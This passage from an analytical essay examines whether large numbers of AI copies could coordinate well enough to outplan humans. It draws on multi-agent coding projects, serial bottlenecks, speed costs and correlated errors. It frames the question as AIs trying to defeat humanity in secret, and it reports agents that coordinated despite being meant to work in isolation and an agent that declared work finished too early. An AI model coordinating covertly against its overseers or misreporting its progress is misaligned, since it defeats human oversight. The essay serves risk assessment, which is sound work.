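Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system that searches the web to answer difficult questions. A lead agent divides the question among three to five subagents, or more than ten for complex research. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project from early 2026 in which 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. The agents had no leader, so each chose its own next task and claimed it by putting a text file in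 a shared folder. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) reports that hundreds of agents at Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, worked on a web browser for close to a week.

Dividing the work caused problems even in the smallest of these groups. At first, Anthropic's lead agent gave its subagents short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also created as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic fixed these problems by having the lead agent give each subagent a goal, an output format, advice on sources and clear boundaries, and by adding rules about how many subagents to use for a question.

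Carlini's agents worked well in parallel as long as the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could pick a different one. They got stuck compiling the Linux kernel, which was one enormous task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini himself came up with the solution, which was to have GCC, an established compiler, compile a random selection of most of the kernel's files and leave the rest to the new compiler. Each agent could then find and fix bugs in different files.

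Cursor's first design gave all agents equal status and a shared file showing who was doing what. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, and agents often held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that 20 agents slowed to the throughput of one to three. A version without locks reduced the delays, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes because none of them was responsible for the whole project.

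Cursor then tried putting one agent in charge. It had to plan, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the project was complete, and under this load it sometimes stopped running other agents or declared the work finished too early. Cursor succeeded with a hierarchy, in which a planner at the top divided the project and could hand each part to a subplanner, which could divide it again. Each worker at the bottom had its own copy of the code and sent back a single report with its results and concerns.

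Cursor also had to give up some quality control. It removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's changes, because that agent became a bottleneck once hundreds of workers depended on it. A human reviewer would have become a bottleneck even sooner. Requiring every change to be completely correct also slowed the project badly, because many agents would rush to fix the same small error and get in each other's way. Lin found it better to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and suggested fixing them before release. The agents made about 1,000 changes to the code per hour at their peak, but Lin later acknowledged that the browser fell far short of polished software.

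Later in 2026, Cursor ran something closer to a controlled experiment. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares the company's old and new coordination systems on the same job, rebuilding the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Both systems used the same models and had the same time limit. The agents could not see SQLite's source code or the tests Cursor used to grade them.

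The two systems differed most with the model Grok 4.5. Under the old system, agents made 68,000 changes in two hours and produced more than 70,000 conflicts, in which two agents had changed the same code in incompatible ways. One file, which 1,173 agents had worked on, accounted for 7,771 of these conflicts. Cursor paused the run. Under the new system, the agents made changes at about a seventieth of the rate, had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of the tests. Across four combinations of models, the new system scored between 73% and 85% after four hours, and the old one scored between 11% and 77%.

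Several changes to the system contributed to this. Under the old system, planners that didn't know about each other sometimes built the same component twice. Under the new one, they had to ensure that no two branches of the hierarchy decided the same question, and agents recorded important decisions in shared documents. When two changes conflicted, a neutral third agent resolved the dispute. If a file grew so large that agents' changes to it kept conflicting, the system blocked new changes until another agent split it up.

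This is good evidence for one part of Phil Trammell's proposal, that better tools can raise the number of workers a project can usefully employ, because the models stayed the same and only their coordination improved. It does not let us estimate the parallel exponent, since Cursor did not test how the results changed with the number of agents. Lin also mentions runs in which one model did the whole job alone, but Cursor graded these only informally, so even the advantage over a single agent remains unmeasured.

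In an internal test of Anthropic's search system, a team of agents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. But teams generally used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents about 4 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. In a separate analysis of a web-search benchmark, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from extra thinking rather than the division of labor. This weakens the result as evidence for teamwork but matters less for Karnofsky's argument, in which extra copies would also do extra thinking.

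Working in parallel did not obviously make the groups more capable than their individual members. Carlini's agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000, and their compiler could build a working version of Linux. But the code it generated ran less efficiently than GCC's, even when GCC's optimisations were all turned off, and by the end new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created several major compilers and programming languages, reviewed the result and judged it a competent textbook implementation.

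### Whether copies coordinate better than people

One reply is that copies of an AI would not have some of the problems that human organisations have. Trammell points out that new copies can start with the same weights and context, which addresses the training delay behind Brooks's law. If the five newcomers in the example above needed no training, the team of ten would finish in two weeks instead of 4.25. Trammell adds that AI models will presumably not leave to start competing companies, as human researchers do. Copies also have no careers to protect, so they lack one common human motive for hiding a failure or hoarding information.

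Improvements in coordination can also spread faster among copies. A company that finds a better way of working has to persuade and retrain its staff, which may take years. Cursor stopped planners from duplicating each other's designs by changing their instructions, which any new agent can follow from the moment it starts. Human organisations have had centuries to learn how to coordinate, while Cursor went from a shared file that paralysed 20 agents to a working hierarchy of hundreds within months.

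Agents that share weights still need onboarding, because the weights contain what the model learned in training and nothing about the current state of a project. Carlini's agents began each of nearly 2,000 sessions with no knowledge of the compiler and spent significant time learning their way around it. Running more copies of an agent that already knows the project would avoid this, but a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. Part of each copy's limit would be taken up by text the original had read for its own part of the work, much of which the copy wouldn't need.

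Giving all copies the same knowledge may not even be desirable. Lin suspects that Cursor's hierarchy succeeds mainly because it keeps each agent's context small, and less because the agents work in parallel. A planner never has to read low-level code, and a worker never has to think about the whole project. If he is right, copies that share more context will misunderstand each other less but have less room for their own tasks.

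Copies that start out identical also learn different things as they work, and in current systems they have to share what they learn in words. Kim and colleagues think some information is unavoidably lost when an agent compresses what it knows into a message. They also suggest that future models might exchange their internal representations directly, which could change how well large groups perform. In a hierarchy with six levels, even a modest improvement in communication at each level would make a large difference at the top. Humans cannot exchange internal representations this way, so the possibility is one of the better reasons to expect copies to surpass human organisations eventually.

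Having no salary or reputation to protect helps AI agents less than it seems to. Cursor's planners sometimes kept reversing each other's changes to the same files, even when they knew about each other, because they had different ideas of what the code should be. Workers whose changes conflicted tended to overwrite the other agent's work or abandon their own. Agents with equal status avoided the hardest tasks, much as employees do when nobody will hold them responsible. Narrow assignments and incomplete information were enough to produce this behaviour, which would look selfish in a person.

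Copies with identical weights can also have different aims. A copy told to finish one component may damage another component, just as a sales department can make promises that the engineers can't keep. Shared documents and neutral referees can settle such disputes when all the copies want the same final outcome. If their different tasks and experiences led them to want different final outcomes, better coordination tools would not be enough, and the copies would have to bargain as people do.

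In all of these projects, people designed the coordination system, noticed when it failed and repaired it. AIs trying to defeat humanity would have to do this themselves, and probably in secret. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that large numbers of OpenAI agents had coordinated though they were supposed to work in isolation. An objector therefore can't safely assume that large groups of agents will coordinate only when people arrange it.

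The programming projects also had automatic checks that a conflict would not offer. When two parts of a program no longer fit together, the compiler usually reports an error within minutes, and a test suite can show which change caused it. Cursor relied on these checks when it let agents deliberately break shared code. The resulting errors led every affected agent to a comment explaining the change, and each then corrected its own part. A group planning against an adaptive opponent has no such test, so it may not discover that two parts of its plan don't fit together until the plan fails.

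## Steps that must come one after another

Even a perfectly coordinated group has to wait when one step depends on another. If a chemist needs the result of one test to design the next, a thousand extra chemists can't start the second test any sooner. A project's critical path, the chain of such steps that takes longest, sets its minimum completion time.

Amdahl's law treats all unsplittable work alike, but it also matters what that work consists of. Steps have to follow one another for at least three reasons:

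- Thought builds on earlier thought. A mathematician can't use an intermediate result that nobody has found yet.
- Computation takes time to finish. Training adjusts a model's parameters a little at a time, and each adjustment starts from the result of the last, so researchers who want to study the trained model have to wait for the run to end.
- The outside world takes its own time. Nobody on the project can decide how quickly cells grow in a laboratory test, when a delivery of parts arrives or when an opponent makes the next move.

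An AI that thinks faster gets through the thought sooner, and better chips may shorten the computation. Neither makes the cells grow faster.

### Problems that resist splitting

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that many problems in machine learning require more steps in sequence, and that extra parallel computation alone can't solve them. Their example is Sudoku. Several people could fill in different blanks of an easy puzzle at once, but the blanks in a hard puzzle depend on each other, so the solver has to work through a long chain of deductions. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

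Their definition comes from the theory of computation. A problem is parallel if a circuit of simple logic gates can solve it while staying within two limits as the input size n grows. The circuit's width, roughly the number of gates working at once, may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Its depth, the number of gates that must act one after another, may grow no faster than some fixed power of log n. Every other problem is inherently serial. For example, if depth grows as the square of log n, going from a thousand inputs to a million makes the circuit only four times as deep, while a method that handles the inputs one by one would need a thousand times as many steps.

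Computer scientists widely believe that some problems an ordinary computer can solve efficiently are inherently serial, though nobody has proved it. One likely example is predicting the result of Rule 110, which repeatedly updates a row of cells, setting each one according to its own state and its neighbours'. The rule has only eight cases, yet there seems to be no general way to find a distant row without working through the rows before it. Predicting the positions of many colliding balls is another likely example. Liu and colleagues also construct decision problems in which computing even an approximately optimal strategy is inherently serial. These problems are closer to what AIs in a conflict would face.

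A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so it can't carry out a long chain of deductions in a single pass. Writing out its reasoning lets it do so over many passes, because each new token builds on the ones before it. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Aggarwal and Welleck on four mathematics benchmarks, in which longer chains of reasoning consistently beat a majority vote among several attempts that used the same total number of tokens.

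For groups of agents, this suggests that a million copies that each think for an hour may fail at a problem that one copy would solve in a month. Brute force can sometimes help. If each step has ten possible results, a million copies can work out in advance what to do after every possible sequence of six results, so the right answer is ready when the real results come in. But twelve steps would take a trillion copies. Similarly, making a circuit shallower often means making it exponentially wider.

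The hypothesis concerns the general case of a problem as the input grows without limit, so it leaves open how much of a real project is serial. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most cases in practice, or give a good enough approximation. Majority voting is also a poor test of teamwork, because the voters all attempt the same task instead of dividing it. Serial problems slow human planners too, so the side that thinks faster has the advantage.

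### A project with a 60-day critical path

Suppose a project needs 1,000 worker-days of thinking and coordination takes no time. The project's critical path is 60 days long, made up of 40 days of thought and 20 days of waiting for tests and deliveries.

Ten workers need at least 100 days, because each has 100 days of thinking to do. A hundred workers finish within 70 days, as long as nobody sits idle when there is a task to start. A million workers finish in 60 days, with nearly all of them having nothing to do, and a billion would finish no sooner.

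If the copies thought 50 times as fast as people, the 40 days of thought would take 0.8 of a day. The tests and deliveries would still take 20 days, so the project would finish in about 21 days, with 96% of that time spent waiting. A single fast copy would finish sooner than a million copies at human speed. It could do all 1,000 days of thinking in 20 days, so it would finish within 40 days even if it did no thinking while it waited.

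These figures assume that no other chain of steps in the project includes more than 20 days of waiting. A chain with 10 days of thought and 25 days of waiting takes 35 days at human speed, so it doesn't delay the project. At 50 times human speed it takes 25.2 days, which makes it the new critical path. Experience with human workers may therefore be a poor guide to which steps would limit a faster workforce.

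### Fewer, faster copies

Most of the million copies are idle, so whoever runs them could use the same computing power to run fewer copies faster. This is the main reply to the objection from serial steps, and Tom Davidson makes the same reply to the objection from a low parallel exponent.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland support this reply with a thought experiment about three AI companies. All three have the same total computing power, 10 million H100-years, where one H100-year is a year's use of an Nvidia H100 chip.

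| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a leading AI company | Mixed, as after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose 200,000 AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so each does 50 years of thinking in one calendar year.

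Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. He argues that if having so much less labor slows progress at least tenfold, having so much more should speed it up by at least a similar factor. His best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who expects AutomatedCorp to gain little has to explain why today's companies happen to be at a point where losing labor would slow progress greatly but adding it would barely help.

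Most of the extra labor comes from speed. A commenter on the post noted that with λ at 0.4, multiplying the number of workers by 50 is worth only about as much as making them five times faster (50^0.4 ≈ 4.8). At the average λ of 0.2 that Sequeira and Neves found, it is worth about as much as making them 2.2 times faster. A 50-fold increase in speed is worth a factor of 50 whatever λ is. The post also allows for a penalty that gets worse as companies grow. Greenblatt and Lifland gave AutomatedCorp 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp, but cut SlowCorp's staff only to a fifth of NormalCorp's. This treats λ as about 0.7 for the smaller difference in staff and 0.3 for the larger one, so each difference is worth about a factor of three.

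The argument depends on gains and losses being roughly symmetrical, and they may not be. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farm, where a hundredth of the usual water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times as much would add little. They doubt that AI research is like this, because the computing power it uses has grown more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years without labor and computing power falling badly out of balance. A commenter raised a seemingly stronger objection, that researchers have adapted their methods to the present ratio of labor to computing power. Part of SlowCorp's disadvantage would therefore come from using methods that don't suit its ratio, and AutomatedCorp would get no matching benefit. A fairer comparison would give SlowCorp time to adapt, and its disadvantage would then probably be smaller than tenfold.

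The thought experiment also sets aside one kind of serial step. A company with 50 real years could spend five of them training a model on 50,000 chips. AutomatedCorp has only one calendar year, so it would have to do the same training in about five weeks on 2.5 million chips, which is possible only if the run can be split that far. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore any advantage AutomatedCorp would get from longer runs. Their estimate therefore concerns the value of faster thought, and it doesn't show that every computation could be sped up to match.

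### What speed costs

Model speeds rose sharply in 2026. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) announced a model that produced more than 1,000 tokens per second, but it was a smaller version of another model. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most intelligent model, that produces up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 34,000 words a minute, over 200 times as fast as a person speaks. Models often write far more than a person would need to solve the same problem, so this doesn't measure how fast they think. But these speeds make the 50-fold speed in the thought experiment look less far-fetched.

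When a model writes faster, its tasks speed up by less than its writing does. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), an announcement by Cerebras, whose chips run the service, reports that the fast version completed a benchmark of professional knowledge work 5.6 times as fast as the standard one. If the model wrote 14 times as fast throughout, about 12% of the original time must have gone to something else, such as running programs. Even a model that wrote infinitely fast would then complete the benchmark less than nine times as fast as the standard version. Cerebras was testing its own product, but it has little reason to understate the gain.

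Speed is difficult to increase because a model generates its tokens one after another, and ordinary AI chips must repeatedly move the model's weights from memory as it does so. Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer and keeps the weights on them. In August, OpenAI offered the service only to selected customers and planned to widen access as capacity grew, so nobody could then have run hundreds of millions of copies this way.

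Customers also pay more per token for faster versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a standard price of $10 per million input tokens, while its *Flagship models* price list gives $60 for the Ultrafast version. For the newer GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI charges three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. In February 2026, Willison reported that Anthropic was charging six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was only 2.5 times as fast. Six times the standard price now seems to buy much more speed than it did then.

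These prices can be used to compare a few fast copies with many standard ones on the same budget. Suppose that paying six times as much per token makes a copy 14 times as fast. A fast copy then processes 14 times as many tokens per hour and costs 84 times as much to run, so the budget for 8,400 standard copies pays for only 100 fast ones. The fast group achieves about 2.4 times as much as the standard group if λ is 0.4, but only about 0.6 times as much if λ is 0.7. The two groups achieve the same amount when λ is about 0.6, the value Forethought uses.

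At these prices, running fewer, faster copies is worthwhile only if the penalty for parallel work is fairly severe. On the terms that Willison reported, λ would have had to be below about 0.34. The earlier example, in which 10,000 copies ran a hundred times as fast on the hardware of a million, therefore made the reply look stronger than it is, because it assumed that speed cost nothing extra. But prices also reflect scarcity and profit margins, and AIs with their own hardware would care only about the underlying cost. They might also accept a lot of waste to finish a project with a long critical path sooner.

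Thinking faster does not shorten the time spent waiting. If standard copies thought at human speed, copies 14 times as fast would finish the 60-day project in about 23 days. Going from 14 times to 50 times human speed would save only two more days.

Faster thinkers can sometimes reduce the number of waits. In the 20 days the project spends waiting, a copy at 50 times human speed could do another 1,000 days of thinking, and might design a more informative test or find a plan that needs fewer deliveries. OpenAI reports a modest example from its own research. Its staff often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, but with Ultrafast they can go through this cycle several times in a working day. A faster model may help when most of the delay comes from running or consulting it, but it would not shorten an experiment in which cells must grow for a week.

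Waiting for an opponent differs from waiting for a delivery because the opponent is also waiting for a move. A side that thinks 50 times as fast has 50 times as much thinking time between moves. When the opponent does something unexpected, a small group of fast copies could therefore revise its plan much sooner than a million slow ones.

### Where AI has sped up only part of the work

Software companies provide some evidence of what happens when AI speeds up one stage of a process and people still do the others. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company trying to increase their output. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineering productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which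 colleagues can review before it is merged into the main version.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this increase was due to AI. He et al. compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same months, and estimated a gain of about 46% from using the tools. They caution that developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

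Review then became the slow step. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to handle. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The company kept up mostly by letting more work bypass human reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer left a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

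*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all the tools together, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

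The researchers attribute the difference to human work in the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and human effort at the next is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input replaces another, and below 1 the scarcer input ends up limiting output. Suppose that code C and human effort H count equally. The standard formula for an elasticity of 0.25 is then

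output = (½C^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

If both start at 1 and only C doubles, output rises by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

Counting releases could understate what developers achieved, since one release may contain more new features than another. But Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new applications rose in most of them from mid-2025, yet total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any. Either many of the additional apps were poor or users needed longer to find them, and the data can't show which. If the cause was slow discovery, developers must wait for users, and faster programming doesn't remove that wait.

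Neither study shows that a workforce made entirely of AIs would have the same bottleneck. Reviewing code is cognitive work, so in the 60-day project it would be part of the 40 days that faster copies can shorten. An elasticity between AI output and human effort is also little help in predicting how a process with no human effort would perform. If the human stages limit output, automating most of the process achieves little until AIs take over the last human stage, and then output could rise suddenly. Small gains today are therefore weak evidence that full automation would also bring small gains.

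The studies are also a poor guide to how much waiting would remain. Software needs few physical tests or deliveries, while AIs building military equipment would need many. The researchers didn't measure any project's critical path, so we can't use their results to estimate how much sooner a project would finish if every worker were an AI.

They also leave open whether AI reviewers are good enough to replace human ones. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise as automated review spread. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers warn that the measure misses many defects and long-term maintenance problems. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, so AI reviewers were mostly checking code that other AIs had written. If the reviewers tended to overlook the same faults as the AIs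 that wrote the code, the company might not discover those faults until the software failed.

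## Copies that make the same mistakes

A reviewer is useful when they notice faults the author missed. Human reviewers usually catch some of these because no two people have had the same education and experience. Copies of one AI have all had the same training, so whatever leads one copy into a mistake may lead the others to approve it.

### Why a group can beat its members

The standard explanation of why groups can judge better than individuals is the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers. Each person has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and the votes are independent, so learning that one person is wrong tells you nothing about whether another is. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group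 grows.

If each voter is right 60% of the time, three voters together reach the right answer 65% of the time, 11 voters 75%, and 101 voters 98%. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the group less accurate. A group of 101 people who are each right 40% of the time reaches the right answer only 2% of the time.

The improvement depends on the votes being independent, so that different people are wrong about different questions and the others outvote them. If all 101 voters took their answer from the same newspaper, the majority would be right exactly as often as the newspaper.

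### How many judges a million copies are worth

Copies of an AI fall somewhere between these extremes. The error correlation, ρ (rho), measures how strongly two copies' mistakes go together, from 0 for independent mistakes to 1 for identical ones.

Its effect is easiest to work out for estimates. Suppose that N copies each estimate how many days an opponent needs to repair a damaged system, and that the group uses the average. Let v be the variance of one copy's error, a measure of its typical size squared. Adding up the N variances and the N(N − 1) terms for pairs of copies, and dividing by N², gives

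variance of the average = v · (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The average of m independent estimates has a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the N copies are worth:

m = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

m never exceeds 1/ρ, however large N becomes. This is Amdahl's law again, with ρ in place of the share of work that cannot be split.

| Error correlation ρ | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies | Ceiling |
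|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | none |

If one copy's estimate is typically off by ten days, the average of a million independent estimates would be off by about 15 minutes. With ρ at 0.01, the average would be off by a day. With ρ at 0.3, it would be off by five and a half days, which is about as accurate as the average of three independent estimates. This limit applies only to the quality of a shared judgment, so a million copies can still write a million different programs.

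Majority voting has a simpler limit. If every copy is wrong on the same 10% of questions, the vote can't score above 90%. Suppose each copy is right 80% of the time on the other questions, with independent mistakes. One copy then scores 72%, 101 copies score almost 90%, and a million score about the same. The correlation ρ is about 0.29 in this example, so by the formula any large number of copies is worth about three and a half independent judges. But three independent judges with 72% accuracy would score only 81% by majority vote. So ρ is a rough guide to voting, because the result depends on whether most copies are right about each question.

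Voting can even make a group less accurate than its members. Suppose each copy answers 100 yes-or-no questions, with a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 40% chance on each of the other 50. One copy gets about 65 right. A vote among 101 copies gets about 51, because the majority is nearly always wrong on the harder half.

### When one success is enough

Copies don't need to agree if somebody can recognise a right answer, for example by running a program's tests or trying a password. One correct answer among a thousand attempts is then enough, because it doesn't need a majority. As with Nelson's parallel development projects, more attempts raise the chance of at least one success. If k attempts are independent and each has a chance q of succeeding, that chance is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

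Shared blind spots limit this kind of search too, but only where q is zero. Imagine 100 problems. Each copy has an even chance of solving 20 of them and a 1% chance of solving another 30, and no copy would try the ideas needed to solve the other 50. One attempt at each problem solves about 10, ten attempts solve 23, a hundred solve 39, and either a thousand or a million solve 50.

Models of the GPT-5 generation seem to have followed a curve like this on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems with known answers. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of GPT-5, which showed that another 100 attempts would not solve many more problems. Even when Epoch pooled more than 120 runs of various models, the share of problems solved at least once seemed likely to level off below 70%. Newer models have passed that level.

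In a harder test, *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave AI models 68 unsolved conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues such problems, picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. Five models got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

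Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. It reportedly solved five problems across all attempts, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. About eleven times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and the other two in one of three attempts each. It made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, two to five at each, and solved none of them.

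These results suggest that almost any copy could solve the same few problems, and that most problems were too hard for all of the copies. If the 56 problems had been like the two that Astra solved once in three attempts, 172 failures in a row would have been practically impossible. The average chance of success per attempt on those 56 was probably below 2%.

But 172 failures don't rule out a small chance of success. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, all 172 would still fail about 18% of the time, yet 500 attempts at each problem would solve nearly all the problems. The budgets and set-ups also varied, so the extra attempts don't isolate the effect of repetition.

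A copy that failed may still have found the right argument and then run out of money while writing it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Copies also didn't always use the same argument. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six solutions to one problem contained three distinct arguments, and that the four solutions to another also contained three.

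The results were also soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, 12 more than Astra had solved in the attempts reported in September. Many of the solutions came from a large release of mathematical results that month, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an unreleased internal model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that a single agent produced almost all of the 372 results from a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro session, which is too little for a swarm of 10,000 agents.

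A different model therefore seems to have solved problems that repeated attempts by Astra had not. That supports the objector's view that more copies are a poor substitute for a better mind, though it also means this limit may last only until the next model. The comparison is loose. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, and Leech and colleagues found that the company had published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how much searching produced the others.

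### How alike language models are

Nobody has measured ρ for strategic plans. The nearest evidence comes from exam questions, hiring decisions and creative writing.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of different models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first set had 71 models' answers to about 14,000 questions, and the second had 349 models' answers to about 12,000. When both models in a pair got a question in the first set wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In the second set, which offered more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

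Pairs of models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on more of their mistakes than other pairs did. When two closely related models from Meta were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. That rate may be a better guide to how copies would behave than the rate for the average pair. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. If this continues, voting will help less as individual models become better judges.

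These figures cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of ρ. They may also exaggerate how much the models share a flaw, because some wrong answers are tempting to anybody, and an error in the answer key causes every model that answers correctly to be marked wrong in the same way.

In the same study, a model that graded others against its own answers overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. AI reviewers could miss errors in AI-written code for the same reason. In the study's simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the 20 rankings had been independent, about 0.3% would have got none (0.75^20). With only five or six independent firms, roughly 20%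 would have got none. Some of the agreement between firms was presumably correct, since an unsuitable applicant should rank low at every firm.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of how similar a single model's answers to open-ended requests are. The researchers collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They used software to turn each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and scored the similarity of every pair. Unrelated responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical ones would score 1. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

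Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They argue that unrelated responses are too low a baseline, since any two sensible answers to one request will share a topic and a style. They instead measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. In the original data, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even under a setting meant to increase variety. Some real convergence therefore remains, but much less than first appeared.

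We also don't know that people would be more varied. In a new sample from 15 models, 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river, but people have been making that comparison since ancient Greece. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett (2025), a study cited by Kim, Garg and colleagues, did compare models with people and found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

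### Diversity against ability

In 2004, the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published a well-known theorem that seems to show that a varied group can outperform a group of the best individuals. In their model, each problem solver improves a solution by their own method until they get stuck, and another then continues from there. The group stops when nobody can improve the solution further.

Suppose six possible designs are numbered from worst to best. Solver A can turn designs 1, 2 and 3 into design 4, and design 5 into design 6, but can't improve design 4. Solver B can only turn design 4 into design 5. On its own, A does better than B, since it reaches at least design 4 from every starting point. But a thousand copies of A that start from design 1 all stop at design 4, while A and B together reach design 6.

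Hong and Page assumed that no solver always finds the best solution alone, that for every other solution somebody in the population can improve it, and that one type of solver performs better alone than all others. They compared a group of solvers drawn at random from a pool with an equally large group of the pool's best individual performers. The random group performs better if the pool and the groups are large enough.

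The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised Hong and Page's theorem in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2014. She showed that the published version needed an extra assumption to be true, and argued that with this assumption it is trivial. A large enough pool contains many solvers of the single best type, so the top performers are all identical and achieve no more as a group than one of them would. The random group is large enough to contain every type, and Hong and Page assumed that for any imperfect solution, some type can improve it. The result follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so it is very weak evidence about whether real teams should prefer diversity to ability.

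Thompson's criticism is sound, but the theorem's most artificial feature when applied to people, that the best experts are identical, is realistic for AIs, since a million copies of the best model start out identical. The example of A and B shows why such a group can get stuck where one copy does. Adding a different model wouldn't necessarily help, because the group would gain nothing from B if B also got stuck at design 4.

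### Making copies differ

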